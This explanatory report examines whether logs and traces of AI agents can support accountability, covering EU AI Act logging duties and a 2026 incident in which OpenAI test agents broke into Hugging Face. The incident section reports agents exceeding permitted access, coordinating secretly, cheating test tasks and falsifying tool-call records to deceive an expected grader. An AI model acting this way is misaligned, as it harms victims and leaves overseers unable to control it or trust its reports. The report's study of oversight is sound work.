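# Accountability for autonomous AI agents: can records of what they do support compliance and the attribution of harm?

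## What an agent leaves behind, and what accountability needs from it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as databases, email or a web browser. Agents now send messages, move money, change software and enter other organisations' systems, often with nobody watching the individual steps. When an agent causes harm, the people affected usually see the result first and need records to work out what led to it. A log is a stored list of events, each with a time and some fields describing what happened. A trace links the log entries from one run to show its steps in order. The EU AI Act and other laws have begun to require such records. Whether these records are enough to determine who must answer for a harm depends on how agents run, who keeps which part of the record, and what accountability means.

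### How an agent run works

A run begins with an instruction. Software around the model passes it the instruction, along with standing instructions from whoever set up the agent and a list of available tools. The model then responds with text for the user or a request to use a tool. A request contains the tool's name and its arguments, such as a customer number. The software, not the model, carries out or refuses the request and returns the result to the model, which then responds again. This cycle repeats until the task ends. The agent may also hand part of the work to another agent, which goes through the same cycle under its own instructions.

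OpenAI's developer guide *Tracing* uses "turn" for the series of model responses and tool calls that a user's message sets off, and "span" for each recorded step within it. The guide reproduces a turn in which a main agent started two subagents, one to run a command and one to fetch documents. The turn took 1 minute 37 seconds and produced 24 spans: 3 for the agents, 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls. Together the agents used 252,468 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Nobody reads that much for every turn, so in practice people open the record when they already suspect a problem.

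How much a span contains depends on settings. Tracing is on by default, and OpenAI's dashboard shows inputs, outputs, durations and outcomes, although many fields are qualified in the guide with "when recorded" or "when available". Developers who build agents with OpenAI's separate software kit can switch tracing off. According to the kit's *Tracing* page, organisations that have a zero data retention agreement with OpenAI get no traces from the kit.

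OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared format for traces that was still in development in April 2026, requires traces to name the operation and the model's provider. Recording the agent's instructions and the content of its messages is opt-in. If a developer keeps those defaults, an investigator can tell from the trace that the agent called a certain model at a certain time, but not what the model read or wrote. The caution is reasonable because messages are full of personal data, but the omitted content is often what a later dispute is about.

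### One email, step by step

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, illustrate the difficulty with an ordinary office case. A company's agent queries customer records, drafts an email and tries to send it. A policy check blocks the email. The agent rewrites the text, an employee approves the new version, and the email goes out. The next day the recipient reports that it disclosed information it should not have. With invented times and names, a fairly complete trace might look like this:

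```
10:02:11  instruction  employee A: reply to R's question
10:02:14  tool call    customer_records.query    result: 3 records
10:02:31  tool call    email.send, draft 1       result: blocked, rule 6
10:02:40  model        output: draft 2
10:02:42  approval     request to employee B
10:06:05  approval     employee B: yes
10:06:06  tool call    email.send, draft 2       result: sent
```

Without the block and the two approval lines, the record looks like a clean run, with a question, a lookup and an answer. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor with only this shorter record cannot tell a normal execution from a retry that got round the policy. They also found that retries, approvals and handovers between agents are the steps existing tools most often leave out.

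Even the full seven lines do not include either draft or explain what rule 6 forbids. They also do not show whether employee B read the email or only clicked a button in a queue of forty. The complaint is missing too because it reached the company by another route, so somebody has to connect it to this run by hand.

### Who holds which part

At least four parties could make a record of the email run, and each would see a different piece of it.

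| Party | What its record can show | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that went into the model and came out, including both drafts | Whether the email ever left the company |
| Deployer (the company using the agent) | The instruction, the block, the approval and their order | How the provider built or changed the model |
| Operator of the email tool | The account, the time and the message it delivered | Draft 1, if the block came before the call reached the tool |
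| Recipient | The email itself | Everything that came before it |

The deployer holds the most detailed record here and also has the most to lose by disclosing it. The fragments become even harder to connect after the run ends, because people paste the agent's output into reports, tickets and other emails without recording which run produced it. Nian and colleagues therefore treat incomplete records as normal for agents that work across several organisations.

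A trace of the run is also only one kind of record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model the customer was talking to, which settings were active, and who had approved that version for use. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, engineers' tools and email threads. In the email case, too, the trace doesn't identify who gave the agent access to customer records.

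### What accountability adds to a record

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, was writing about European institutions, and by forums he meant parliaments, courts, auditors, professional bodies and interest groups. His definition also fits companies fairly well. In the email case, the actor is the company, or perhaps employee B, and the forum could be a data protection authority, a court or the company's own compliance office. The agent itself is a poor candidate for the actor because it can output an explanation or even an apology on request, but it cannot be fined or dismissed.

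Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, an actor is only handing over information. He also rejects transparency as a substitute for accountability, because a company can publish every log it has without any particular body examining them. Another problem he raises is "many eyes", where an actor faces several forums with different standards and information needs. In the email case, a court would want to know about cause and loss, while a compliance office would care more about whether rule 6 works, so a log designed for one may be of little use to the other.

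Accountability describes a relation between parties, while several related terms describe systems or evidence. Observability, for example, is how far someone can infer a system's condition and behaviour from what it records or emits. Engineers use it to repair systems, and the logs they keep for that purpose can be weak evidence. Du and Chen (2026) argue in *Audita* that debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries arose, or whether any are missing, so every party with money at stake will contest them.

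Traceability means that someone can follow an outcome back to the actions, system versions, data and people that produced it. Auditability also requires the system to leave enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check it. Nian and colleagues, who break auditability down into five conditions, hold that no agent system can be accountable without it. This follows from their definition of accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied and to assign responsibility. That definition is narrower than Bovens's, under which the claim is too strong. A regulator can summon a company that kept no logs and penalise it for not keeping them. Without logs, though, the regulator would struggle to find out what the agent did.

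Legal liability is narrower still. It is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it, which makes it one of the consequences an actor may face. Du and Chen set out the four elements of negligence, the common form of liability for carelessness: a duty, a breach of it, causation and harm. Some of these elements can be present without the others. Suppose employee B approved the email without reading it, but even a careful reader would have missed the problem. B breached a duty, but the breach made no difference to the outcome, so a negligence claim on that ground would probably fail, although B's employer could still demand an explanation.

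### Two older problems

The debate about agents inherits two difficulties from earlier work on responsibility, one of which concerns control. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that a person is responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. For ordinary machines, this principle gives a workable way to divide responsibility between operator and manufacturer. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and takes on responsibility by using it as the manual specifies. If the machine then does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

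Learning machines upset that division. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a large sum is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own parameters since delivery and that nobody could have predicted what it did. If nobody had enough control over the lift, nobody can justly be blamed, which leaves a responsibility gap. Software agents add another difficulty because they act outside their creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may hear of a fault only long after it was possible to intervene.

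The argument applies only partly to current agents. Matthias's lift learns while it operates, whereas the models behind most current agents stay fixed between releases and behave unexpectedly because of new inputs and randomness in how they generate text. The effect on the deployer is similar, since nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do. But Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because a company has complete control over the decision to give an unpredictable agent access to customer records.

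Philosophers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think that nothing can close it, from deflationists, who expect existing institutions to handle the uncertainty. The paper also proves that accountability is impossible under certain formally specified conditions.

Records help with only one part of Matthias's problem. A complete trace, available promptly, widens the observation horizon, so the company can learn of the bad email the same day, but it gives nobody control beforehand. The approval step is supposed to provide that control. Matthias was sceptical of such steps, writing that if every machine could have a human expert checking it, nobody would need the machine. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, adds a more everyday worry, that a human faced with confident output may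 defer to the model and never really make the decision.

The other inherited difficulty is that too many people have some part in the outcome. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The usual remedies are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He instead asked whether each individual's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether it was voluntary.

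Thompson later turned this into practical advice. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) recommends describing the failure narrowly. Even if no single person is responsible for the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, someone may well be responsible for neglecting normal precautions while drilling the well. Thompson faults the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for reporting that "information was not shared" without saying who failed to share it. A log with a field for the event but none for the person responsible has the same defect. Where the harm exceeds what individuals did, Thompson would appoint named overseers so that there is somebody to question next time.

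Bovens observes that courts and regulators often avoid searching for the responsible individuals by holding the organisation to account as a single actor. That works less well when the people involved belong to different organisations, as they commonly do with agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the user's prompt, the standing instructions, the model's output and the behaviour of tools and other agents among the joint causes of an action. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility could become too diffuse to have any force. Still, records help more with this problem of many hands than with a lack of control, because a trace can link steps to names but cannot create control that nobody had.

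### Three questions

Nian and colleagues ask three things about their email: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The sequence resembles Olsen's description of accountability, which *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes and which runs from establishing facts and causes, through applying standards, to sanctioning. The last of the three questions needs a small change, however. "What was responsible" can have a software component as its answer, and a forum cannot question a component. For any case in which an agent does harm, the questions then become:

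- What happened?
- Did it break a rule?
- Who answers for it?

The seven-line trace establishes much of what happened to the email. It doesn't contain the text of draft 2 or the wording of rule 6, and both are needed to determine whether the email broke a rule. Of the people who may have to answer for the email, the trace identifies employees A and B, but not the person who wrote rule 6, the person who gave the agent access to the customer records, or the manager who decided that one click from B was enough.

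## The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs

The company chose to keep the email trace. From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will require logs from "high-risk" systems, a class defined mainly by what a system is for. An agent that answers customers' emails probably falls outside this class. For high-risk agents, the Act does not specify most of what the logs must contain.

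### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 has three paragraphs, and the official text is on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The first paragraph requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. This is a design rule, so it falls on the provider. Nobody has to keep the logs for the system's whole lifetime.

The next paragraph ties the logs to three purposes. The system must be able to record events relevant to:

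- identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The risk can be to health, safety or fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects whether the system complies.

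These are the concerns of product safety law, and they do not include finding out who should answer for a harm. Article 12 requires the system's "functioning" to be traceable at a level appropriate to its purpose. A provider could reasonably design logs that show what an agent did without showing who authorized it to act.

The article's last paragraph contains its only list of required log fields. The list applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list does not require the logs to include the input for a search that wrongly finds nobody. A similar list for the email agent would have legally required its log to identify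 employee B.

For every other high-risk system, engineers have to work out what to log from the Act's three purposes. One interpretation, published by the appliedAI Institute, uses a log of the model's inputs and outputs for all three. It adds version numbers for datasets and an identifier for each training run, so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour back to the data. This suits a model that turns one input into one output, such as a credit score, but it is less clear where an agent's blocked tool calls and human approvals would be recorded.

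### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (activeMind.legal). Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

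Both duties also cover only logs under the party's control. In the email case, the operator of the email tool is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent, so neither article requires it to keep its delivery record. The company that supplies the underlying model is in the same position unless it also provides the agent. Contracts may fill part of this gap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 25(4) of the Act. That article requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could cover logs, but the article does not mention them.

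Six months is ample for the email, since the complaint arrived the next day, but it is short for harms that surface slowly. A rejected job applicant may learn only a year later, from talking to others, that an agent had sorted the applications in a suspicious way. The company first decides whether a longer period is "appropriate", and a regulator reviews that decision afterwards, if at all.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most medium-sized companies have a retention policy but often cannot prove that it covers the AI systems in question.

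### Regulators and fines

Article 99(4) of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of providers' and deployers' duties, including those on logs. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. Giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

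The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for supervising providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks. Most large AI developers sell agents of this type. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and certain systems of police forces, banks and courts. National authorities still supervise these developers' customers. One agent run can therefore leave a provider's log that the AI Office oversees and a deployer's log that a national regulator oversees, a small example of the "many eyes" that Bovens described.

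The six-month minimum for keeping logs also fits poorly with the AI Office's deadlines. A national authority that suspects such a provider can ask the Office to look into the matter, but the Office may take up to four months to say whether it will act. The Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, by which time the logs that would prove it may have been lawfully deleted.

The Office can order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for judging compliance. For some kinds of refusal, such as ignoring a formal demand for information, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. However, a retention order protects only records that still exist when the company receives it, and cannot restore entries that the company has deleted or that the agent never recorded.

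### When the duty begins

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
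| AI in regulated products, under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design would never have to provide logging for it under Article 12, unless the agent was intended for public authorities.

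This exemption may be less useful for agents than for lifts or scanners, because developers often replace the models behind agents. Disputes are likely over whether a new model in an otherwise unchanged agent counts as a significant change of design, and providers would have a reason to argue that it does not.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act as adopted in 2024 does not mention agents. The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" in one place, a list of codes that organisations use when they apply for permission to assess high-risk systems. The code creates no duties for anyone who builds or uses an agent.

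An agent can be classed as high-risk by the same two routes as any other AI system. The first covers regulated products, and safety components of them, that need an outside assessment before sale. The second covers systems whose purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The second route matters more for office agents.

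The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how this works. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected a final version by the end of the year.

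According to the European Commission, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III is exhaustive, and whether a system is covered depends on the purpose its provider intends. An agent that assesses the creditworthiness of companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if its provider also intends it to assess the personal finances of individuals applying for credit.

Human supervision does not change a system's risk class, so a recruitment agent stays in Annex III even if an employee approves each decision. The Act exempts systems from the high-risk class if they only perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks or improve work a person has already finished. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment before launch.

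Splitting the work between several agents does not avoid the high-risk classification either, because the draft treats linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. It expressly applies this rule to agentic systems. Without the rule, a developer could have one agent collect applicants' files, another summarise them and a third rank the summaries, and then argue that most of the chain was clerical.

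The hardest case is an agent sold for any task. Under the draft, if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose. A single line excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. Lawyers at Paul Weiss conclude that providers of agent platforms should exclude high-risk uses in all their documents or expect the heavier duties for high-risk systems.

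Many providers will presumably exclude high-risk uses. If a customer then uses such a provider's agent to screen job applicants, the customer changes the agent's purpose, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must satisfy Article 12. The original provider would ordinarily have to help with documentation and technical access, but the Omnibus lifts that duty if it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The customer would then have to build in logging, even though it did not build the agent and may have little access to its internals.

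### Agents that escape the duty

Annex III does not list sending messages, moving money or changing software as uses in their own right. Article 12 may therefore not require a log for a coding agent that deletes a company's production database, or for a purchasing agent that spends its budget on the wrong goods. The Act classifies systems by the decisions they are meant to influence, but much of the danger from an agent comes from the tools it can use.

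The Act also excludes systems that a developer makes and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Under Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act should not apply to product-oriented research, testing and development either, before a system goes on the market or into service. An agent that a developer runs only for such tests needs no log under Article 12, however capable it is. This exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

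The Act can cover an agent that a company uses only internally, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. Once the rules apply, a developer whose staff use an internal agent to rank job applicants would have to keep logs. It would not have to keep them for an internal agent used to write software, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses.

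Some cases fall in between because AI developers often study the same agents they use for daily work. The phrase "sole purpose" suggests that the research exclusion no longer applies once use is mixed, but a developer could argue that everything it does with an unreleased agent is still development.

### The two draft standards

European standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write them at the Commission's request. If a system follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, it is presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had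 appeared, on quality management, and the others, including those on logging, were still in development.

The draft standard written for Article 12 is prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The committee released it for comment in May 2026. Its clauses cover storing and protecting logs, events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that the deployer needs for monitoring, and continual reassessment of which events to log. According to its introduction, the draft sets requirements "for how to determine exactly which events are logged".

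That wording suggests that the draft gives a method for choosing which events to log but leaves the choice to the provider. The draft also builds on a separate standard for risk management, so the provider will probably choose events based on its own analysis of what could go wrong.

Its companion, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page. It also includes an information model, which gives log entries a shared structure that could help investigators combine records from different companies. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither standard was finished; the international text had reached its final draft and the European one the comment stage. The iTeh page gave June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If that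 date holds, providers will have less than six months to build to that edition before the duty begins.

### The email under Article 12

The email case probably falls outside the Act's logging duty, because answering a customer's question is not a use listed in Annex III. Unless the provider marketed the agent for every purpose, the company could run it without a log and not breach Article 12. Data protection law would still govern the disclosure.

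Suppose instead that the company uses the agent to screen job applicants. The customer records are now applicants' files, R is an applicant, and the email gives R details about another applicant. Recruitment is a listed use. The provider might argue that the part of the agent that writes letters is separate from the part that evaluates people, and the draft guidelines leave some room for this argument. If it fails, Article 12 applies to the whole run.

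| Item in the email case | Position under Article 12 |
|---|---|
| Start and end of the run | Mandatory field only for remote biometric identification |
| Employee A's instruction | Open, though useful for monitoring |
| The query and the files it returned | Open |
| The block on draft 1 | Open, with a strong argument that it is relevant to risk |
| The text of both drafts | Open |
| The wording of rule 6 | Open, and arguably not an event at all |
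| Employee B's approval | Naming the reviewer is mandatory only for remote biometric identification |
| Version of the agent and model | Open, unless a change amounts to a substantial modification |
| Who gave the agent access to the files | Open, and probably outside the agent's own log |

Article 12 leaves open which events to log, but the provider may not leave everything out. A policy check that stops an email full of personal data looks very much like a situation that may present a risk to a fundamental right. A regulator could fairly hold that a log that omits the block fails to serve the purposes in Article 12. But the regulator would have to argue successfully that the block was relevant, perhaps against a provider that had followed a harmonised standard. If there were a list of required fields, the regulator would only have to check whether the entry was there.

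How well the log answers the first of the three questions, what happened, therefore depends heavily on the provider's choices. A log of every tool call would answer most of it. A log of applicants' scores and software errors might satisfy a lenient regulator but contain nothing about the email. Article 12 also does not guarantee a record of the text of draft 2 or the wording of rule 6, which are needed to judge whether the email broke a rule.

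Even without a log, the Act partly settles who is accountable. It gives the provider and the deployer separate duties, so a regulator always has an organisation to summon. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary adds that deployers must ensure competent human oversight. But the log need not show which employee approved this email, or whether the fault lay in the provider's design or the deployer's instructions. The company could therefore comply fully with the logging rules and still be unable to say why R received the email, whether rule 6 forbade it, or who let it through.

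### Whether the wording should stay open

There is a reasonable case for stating the duty in general terms instead of fixing a list of fields to log. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a typical high-risk system was a program that scored or sorted people. A list written then would probably have resembled the one for biometric systems, with an input, a database and a match. It would have had no fields for retries, handovers to other agents or blocked tool calls. A fixed list would also require the same fields for a simple exam-marking tool as for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

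Privacy is also a reason not to require every company to store the text of messages and model outputs, since the stored text would be a new target for thieves. Data protection law takes precedence over Article 19 partly for this reason.

The logging standards that the Commission requested in 2023 remain unfinished, while Parliament and Council amended the Act itself in July 2026. This counts against another common argument for standards, that they can keep up with technology better than legislation can. The standards are also harder to obtain than a law. The German standards body DIN sells the draft from €90.50 on its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page. In January 2025, a complainant questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency and the range of experts on the committee responsible, according to a document of the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about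 EU institutions.

A more serious objection is that companies end up deciding which evidence against them to record. This matters even when they act in good faith, because a provider that selects events from its own risk analysis will log the failures it foresaw. If the analysis covers biased rankings but not an agent that rewrites a blocked email until it passes, the log may omit the retries. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools often omit them.

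The arguments for open wording mostly concern the content of messages and the variety of systems. They are much weaker against requiring a short list of fields for any high-risk agent: an identifier for the run, the versions of the agent and model, each tool call and its outcome, each blocked action, and the identity of anyone who gave an approval. Few of these fields would require storing what people wrote, and Article 12(3) shows that lawmakers can set such a list for one class of system. The Commission could also recommend a list without new legislation. Article 96 already requires it to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, though providers would be free to ignore them.

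## The Hugging Face incident: reconstructing events from a developer's own records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Even if Article 12 had already applied, it would probably not have required a log of these agents, because OpenAI was running them only in internal tests. OpenAI had extensive records anyway, but it took a week after the last intrusion into Hugging Face to recognise that its own agents were responsible. Outside researchers who later examined the records found that some agents had falsified parts of them.

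### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, already described much of what had happened. An autonomous agent system had run the intrusion from start to finish, and the company had logged more than 17,000 of its actions. Within hours, Hugging Face's staff had used AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. But they did not know which model powered the agents. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

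Hugging Face's log was therefore good evidence of what the agents did but not of whose they were. OpenAI did not recognise them as its own either. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on internal accounts. Security staff linked it to a run of ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests how well agents can hack software, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach, and that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.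 OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably involved, and said so publicly on 21 July.

The server name alone would have been ambiguous, because attackers often work through another victim's computers. The credentials were stronger evidence because each company had come across them separately. In the email case, somebody had to match the complaint to the right run by hand. In this incident, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the storage service each held part of the evidence, with no common identifier. A fairly routine request to revoke passwords and keys revealed the connection.

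OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. They repaired and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

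OpenAI says that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This does not identify who should have passed the information on, a defect Thompson also found in the report on the September 2001 attacks. There are decent reasons not to publish an engineer's name, but OpenAI could have stated which role was responsible for escalating the May observation, and to whom.

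OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already had systems for monitoring written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the system's detection of this sort of behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of behaviour.

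### Six days with the records

OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR's report on the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

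The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised on an internal server. Each transcript is the stored text of an agent run, with its instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and results. The copy of the board contained more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board, and some 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

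The email case had one run and one trace, but this incident involved many runs. A single transcript could show an agent picking up a discovery, but not where the discovery came from or how far it spread. The investigators could follow a discovery from one run into hundreds of others by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

They did not have all the transcripts at first. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but the data grew over three visits.

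| Visit | Transcripts available | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | The team could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The team found that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The team found the falsified tool calls and could check how complete the set was |

METR discovered the gap by checking messages from the board against the transcripts. The investigators took a random sample of messages, identified 15 about the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI later repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

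With the fuller set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. They linked six more to an agent in the set or to a program one had left running. This test is useful because it doesn't rely on the developer's word that it has handed over everything: a message that can't be traced to an agent points to a missing transcript. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the test can't reveal activity that is missing from both.

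METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Most of the transcripts lacked some steps, partly because resets of the agents' computers had wiped recent entries, and an unknown number ended early. The agents also communicated through other channels, though the investigators think these carried only a small share of the relevant messages.

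The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and no times for individual actions. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls but stated that it could not reconstruct the rest within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated the times themselves and checked their method against those 20. As a result, the order of events across different agents is partly an estimate, even though that order is very important for determining which agent gave another the idea.

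### Delegating the reading to AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely substantially on the agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

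METR also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted something malicious to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

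GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. It ran about 5% of the agents, and an internal research model ran the rest. The investigators saw no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They argue that they could not have done such an investigation in the time they had without AI. That is surely right, although the time limit was one of the terms of their access. More days, or a second analysis with another developer's model, would have made the results easier to trust.

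Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one, and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own computers. The METR team had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access without those safeguards. An outside investigator may therefore need a model developer's cooperation to analyse the evidence as well as to obtain it.

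### Falsified transcripts

The agents had a reason to interfere with their transcripts. Many had been set ExploitGym tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a companion piece by the Redwood member of the team, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

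At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the command or result shown differed from what happened. All the cases that METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The investigators saw no agent falsify a long series of actions or succeed in rewriting earlier entries.

Even small falsifications matter because they weaken the reason for trusting a transcript. An agent's final message may falsely claim that it sent an email. The tool call and its result are normally better evidence, because the software around the model records them. But if the agent can interfere with that software, the recorded result may be no more reliable than the agent's claim. A tamper-evident record would not solve this by itself, since hash chains and signatures reveal changes made after an entry is stored, and these entries were already false when the system stored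 them.

An investigator then has to look for a record that the agent could not access. In the email case, the operator of the email tool could confirm that the message had left, and the recipient could produce it. For the attack on Hugging Face, the victim's own logs serve the same purpose, but they would not show actions that took place entirely inside OpenAI's systems.

The 7% figure is the share of transcripts with at least one falsified entry, so the share of false entries must be far smaller. The 7% is also a minimum, because the investigators searched for falsification with an AI model that missed some cases they already knew about. More skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

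METR considers it unlikely that the agents did anything much more ambitious that the transcripts don't show. The investigators saw crude tests, and they would have expected to find some intermediate attempts if the agents had gone on to falsify records without leaving evidence. This reasoning is sound for these agents, which developed their methods by trial and error and discussed the results on a shared board. It would be weaker for an agent that already knew how to falsify records undetected.

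The falsified entries probably make little difference to the general account of the incident, because the number of agents involved, the growth of the attack and its rough sequence are based on more than a thousand transcripts, the message board and Hugging Face's evidence. They matter more when a dispute is about one action by one agent. If the only evidence is an entry in that agent's transcript, anyone whose case it weakens, including the developer that kept the records, could point out that agents have falsified such entries before.

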